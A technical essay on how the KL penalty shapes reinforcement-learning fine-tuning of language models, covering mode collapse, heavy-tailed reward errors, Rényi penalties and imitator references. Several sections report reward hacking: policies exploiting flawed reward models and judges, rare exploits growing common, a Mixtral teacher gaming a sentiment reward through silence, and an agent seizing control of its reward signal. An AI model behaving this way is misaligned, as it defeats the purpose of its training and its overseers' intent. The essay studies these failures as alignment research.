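Even if training reaches the reward tilt exactly, the penalty fully preserves only the reference model's proportions among outputs with equal rewards. When β is small, a slight difference in reward can remove almost all variety, and a very rare output can become common if its reward is high enough. Any mistakes in the reward and in the reference model also carry over into the tilt.

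### How rewards change the odds

Dividing the tilt's probability for one output by its probability for another cancels Z:

Q*(y₁)/Q*(y₂) = [P(y₁)/P(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their relative odds at every β. Any output impossible under P also stays impossible, but this rarely matters for language models, which normally give every token sequence a nonzero probability.

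When rewards differ, the result depends on the reward gap divided by β. The table shows how many times more likely the higher-scoring of two outputs becomes when the reference model produces both equally often.

| β | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

A learned reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, so when β is small, noise in the scores can determine which one the policy still produces.

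*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for strategies. If one strategy has the highest reward, it gets nearly all the probability when its lead is large enough relative to β. For the KL penalty, the odds formula gives the threshold. Raising a strategy's probability from 1% to 99% multiplies its odds by 9,801, which takes a lead of about 9.2β over every alternative, or less than 0.01 when β = 0.001.

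*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse (the loss of all but one or a few kinds of output). Its proof shows only that every action keeps a probability above zero. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition but would never appear in practice.

### Is the objective to blame for mode collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons for attributing mode collapse to the target distribution itself rather than to a failure to reach it. Small differences in reward become very large differences in probability when β is small, and when rewards are equal, rare correct answers stay rare however low β is.

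The first reason is strong for graded rewards. The second depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward output to have a high probability. If the reference model gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, the tilt keeps that ratio and so fails their test. But the reference model failed it too, and the tilt has not reduced the variety among correct answers.

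Their own experiment suggests that training adds to the problem. They rewarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, equally for answering 1 or 2. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The exact tilt would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so these runs moved further from the original model than the exact tilt would have.

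Gradient ascent alone can cause such an overshoot, as it did temporarily for the two paths to A in the three-path example. The same kind of training overshoots much more without a penalty. In the three-answer example, where B and C are the right answers, their ratio has grown from 4:1 to about 30:1 by the time 99% of answers are right, and it keeps growing. A KL penalty would eventually restore 4:1, but its effect is weak when β is small.

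Another explanation, from Dymetman, is that the model may be unable to represent the target. In a toy example, a model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't reproduce the reference model's valid sequences in their original proportions. With β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them. The same restricted model could have come much closer to the filtered reference (the reference model without its wrong answers), with a total variation distance of about 0.37 instead of 0.67, but it would have produced more invalid sequences.

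*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also attributes the loss of variety to the way training approaches the target. As β falls, minimising the reverse KL increasingly favours a few outputs, even when the target is varied. The paper suggests instead minimising the forward KL from the reference filtered to its correct answers, which rewards the model for covering all of them.

### Choosing a more varied target

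GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a threshold for good outputs and an anchor z, usually the good output that the reference model finds most likely. Every good output y then receives the reward

r(z) + β[log P(z) − log P(y)].

Rarer outputs get a larger bonus, just large enough to make all good outputs equally likely. In the three-answer example, with exp(1/β) = 4, B is the anchor and the reward for C rises from 1 to 2, which changes the optimum from 20%, 64% and 16% to about 13.5%, 43.2% and 43.2%.

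MARA is designed not to preserve the odds that the ordinary penalty preserves. For good outputs, the term −β log P(y) cancels the reference model's part of the penalty and leaves an entropy bonus. When the outputs are full texts, this brings back a form of the path-counting problem. If one clear proof and a thousand versions padded with nonsense all pass the threshold, the padded versions get almost all the probability. Their low probability under the reference model no longer counts against them, so the reward has to penalize the padding.

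With MARA, models in many runs of the 1-or-2 task learned to give both answers about equally often. On creative questions, a separate reward model scored responses from Qwen3-1.7B at 1.45 with MARA and 1.32 with GRPO, and the average number of distinct kinds of response was 4.14 with MARA and 3.96 with GRPO. A forward-KL version was higher on both measures, at 1.60 and 4.62. But every trained version had less diversity of meaning than the original model. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules on average, with about the same structural variety.

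Other methods change different parts of the objective. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution and reports better results on difficult mathematics, both with one attempt and with many. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for replacing reverse KL with other f-divergences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting that effect. Its method divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. If the update treats that probability as a constant, the optimal policy without a penalty gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

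### How common can a rare output become?

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The tilt multiplies an event's probability by the average of exp(r/β) within the event, divided by Z. The average is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so the probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(1/β). The last column shows the worst case for an event with an initial probability of one in a million, which occurs if the reward is 1 within the event and 0 everywhere else.

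| β | Largest possible growth | Worst case from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The growth is much smaller if the reference model already earns high rewards. If a share s of its outputs earn the maximum, Z is at least s × exp(1/β), so no event's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/s, for any β. The probability of a rare exploit can at most double if the reference model succeeds half the time, but it can grow by a factor of up to 10,000 if the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The penalty therefore gives the least protection on tasks that the reference model rarely solves.

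The same β also changes different models by different amounts. With right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% correct answers takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the success rate and deriving β from it.

The bounds above concern the total reward, so if an agent can earn up to 1 on each of 20 steps, the largest possible growth is exp(20/β).

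Some developers set a KL budget instead of a fixed β. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models chose a target KL, then raised β when the KL was too high and lowered it when the KL was too low. The smallest KL that raises an event's probability from p to q is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| Starting probability | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Made certain |
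|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 nats | 1.06 nats | 6.21 nats | 13.8 nats |
| One in a billion | 0.15 nats | 1.75 nats | 9.67 nats | 20.7 nats |

Raising the probability of an event from one in a million to 10% makes it 100,000 times as common, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 11.5. The KL averages this log ratio over the fine-tuned model's outputs, so the event contributes only a tenth of that, or about 1.15 nats. A KL limit of a few nats can therefore prevent a rare behaviour from becoming nearly certain, but it can't prevent it from becoming common.

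### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even as the KL approaches zero. In the paper, the measured reward is r = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The argument assumes that the error makes the reward heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability S(t) of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. It also assumes that the trained model can make high-reward texts more common without changing their relative proportions. A language model can do this in principle, because it chooses every token and the reward depends on the finished text.

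Now raise the probability of scores above t from S(t) to c/t. The average reward rises by at least about c, while the KL is at most about

(c/t) log(1/S(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/S(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases. Suppose S(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1. Giving scores above 10,000 a probability of 0.1% raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL of only 0.02 nats. Giving scores above a million a probability of one in 100,000 raises it by the same amount, with a KL of 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, S(t) = exp(−t), giving scores above t a probability of 10/t would require about 10 nats at any large t.

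The final assumption is that the true value V is light-tailed. A very small KL then allows very little improvement in V, even if the reward grows without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve V, not that the outputs become disastrous. If V also has a light lower tail, a very small KL prevents a large fall in its average too.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. No reward tilt exists in this case, because Z is infinite at every β. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that reward and KL would more likely grow together. The problem does not arise when the reward is bounded or light-tailed, as with a check that gives only 0 or 1. Clipping a reward makes it bounded, but can be harmful. For example, a trading system rewarded on clipped profits would have no incentive to make gains larger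 or losses smaller once they passed the clipping limits.

The penalty works well if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. The reward r is the true value V plus the error X, so the factor exp(r/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and independence means that exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of V. V therefore has the same distribution as if the reward had contained no error, as long as the tilted distribution exists. But independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among ordinary outputs. Selecting for ever-higher scores then finds ordinary outputs with large positive errors instead of good outputs.

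"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) found little sign of heavy tails in its tests of two open reward models. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and one of them, Starling 7B, also scored 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat. Most results looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for texts that would exploit Starling. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out stronger exploits.

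Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with a Rényi divergence,

D_α(Q‖P) = [1/(α − 1)] log E_P[(Q/P)^α], with α > 1.

A Rényi penalty penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. At α = 2, raising an event's probability from one in a million to 10% requires a Rényi divergence of at least 9.2 nats, compared with 1.06 nats for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the average measured reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, but this doesn't guarantee that the true value improves. The optimum under a Rényi penalty can also give zero probability to every output below a score threshold, which an exact KL tilt never does.

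They tested the idea by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the judge. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the judge's scores did not rise steadily with the training reward. The relationship was steadier with higher-order Rényi penalties. Like Kwa and colleagues, they note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiment was a stress test and doesn't show that current rewards have the problem.

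### When the reference model is only an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question the choice of reference model. Developers may want the fine-tuned model to stay close to what trusted people would do, but the penalty keeps it close to a model that only predicts what those people would do.

KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a fine-tuned model can be close to the imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose the people never take some action, the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, and the fine-tuned model takes it 10% of the time. The KL of the people from the imitator is about one millionth of a nat, and the KL of the fine-tuned model from the imitator is 1.06 nats. But the KL of the fine-tuned model from the people is infinite.

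Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more prior weight. The argument has four parts:

1. Something new eventually happens that has never appeared in the training data. Call it E.
2. For every explanation of the people's behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until E and then switches to maximising the reward. Past data can't tell the two apart.
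3. The switch takes little extra code if E and the reward are simple to describe. If it takes k extra bits, the imitator still gives the switching explanations at least about 2⁻ᵏ of the weight.
4. A fine-tuned model can therefore pursue nearly maximal reward after E for a KL of about k log 2 nats or less. With 20 extra bits, that is about 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime.

This is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is itself bad, for example because an agent could obtain it by taking control of the reward signal, and if the agent can find a policy that obtains it. More training data helps very slowly, because new simple events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

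Their 2024 experiment tested part of this reasoning with Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open model. A fine-tuned copy played a teacher, the original played a student, and a sentiment model rewarded positive replies from the student. The network's design capped the total KL at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 per turn. Most of the KL came from the first few silent replies, after which silence was the likely continuation. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

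GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a share of silent replies. Average KL per token can therefore mislead, since one early change can affect everything that follows. The experiment supports the claim that a KL penalty to an imitator still allows simple, unhuman behaviour. It did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

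Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible explanation. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, the KL from this reference is at least as large as the KL from the trusted people, so a small KL budget keeps the model close to them. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference at scale. Cohen and colleagues also concede that staying close to people could limit how far a model surpasses them.

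Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing KL with total variation distance. Under a total variation budget of 0.1, a model could take an action 10% of the time even if the reference never took it. Any finite KL budget would rule this out.

### Where the penalty helps: imperfect rewards

A learned reward is most accurate on outputs like those it was trained on, which often resemble the reference model's, and the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model near them. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image models, uses the odds formula to show how errors in the reward still matter. If two images are equally likely under the reference model and the reward scores the worse one higher, even the exact tilt produces the worse one more often. A larger β shrinks this difference in probability but can't reverse it.

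*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty. The penalty greatly improved performance with an ordinary learned reward, but was unnecessary with a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. This suggests that the penalty helped by compensating for errors in the reward. It doesn't always succeed. In the study of language-model judges described earlier, models exploited the scores at every penalty strength tested.

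### Does a small KL prevent forgetting?

Fine-tuning on one task can also damage skills on others. The penalty doesn't measure this directly, because it compares the fine-tuned model with the reference model only on the training prompts. Their outputs could match on every mathematics question in training and still differ on questions about law or cooking.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL on the new task nevertheless predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers.

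To study the cause of forgetting, they trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many answer distributions were equally good. A curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL, 80% for total variation and at most 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

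Supervised training on the correct labels closest in KL to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage was not specific to reinforcement learning. On the science task, methods that learned from the model's own samples had a smaller KL than those that learned from fixed examples, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

These results support keeping the KL small, but they don't test the penalty, because the reinforcement learning runs didn't use one. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that learning from a model's own samples already favours nearby solutions. They prove that, under idealised conditions and with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training reaches the fully correct distribution closest in KL to the starting model. Ordinary gradient ascent may not reach it, as shown by the drift from 4:1 to 30:1 in the three-answer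 example. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger KL on one task damages others, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.
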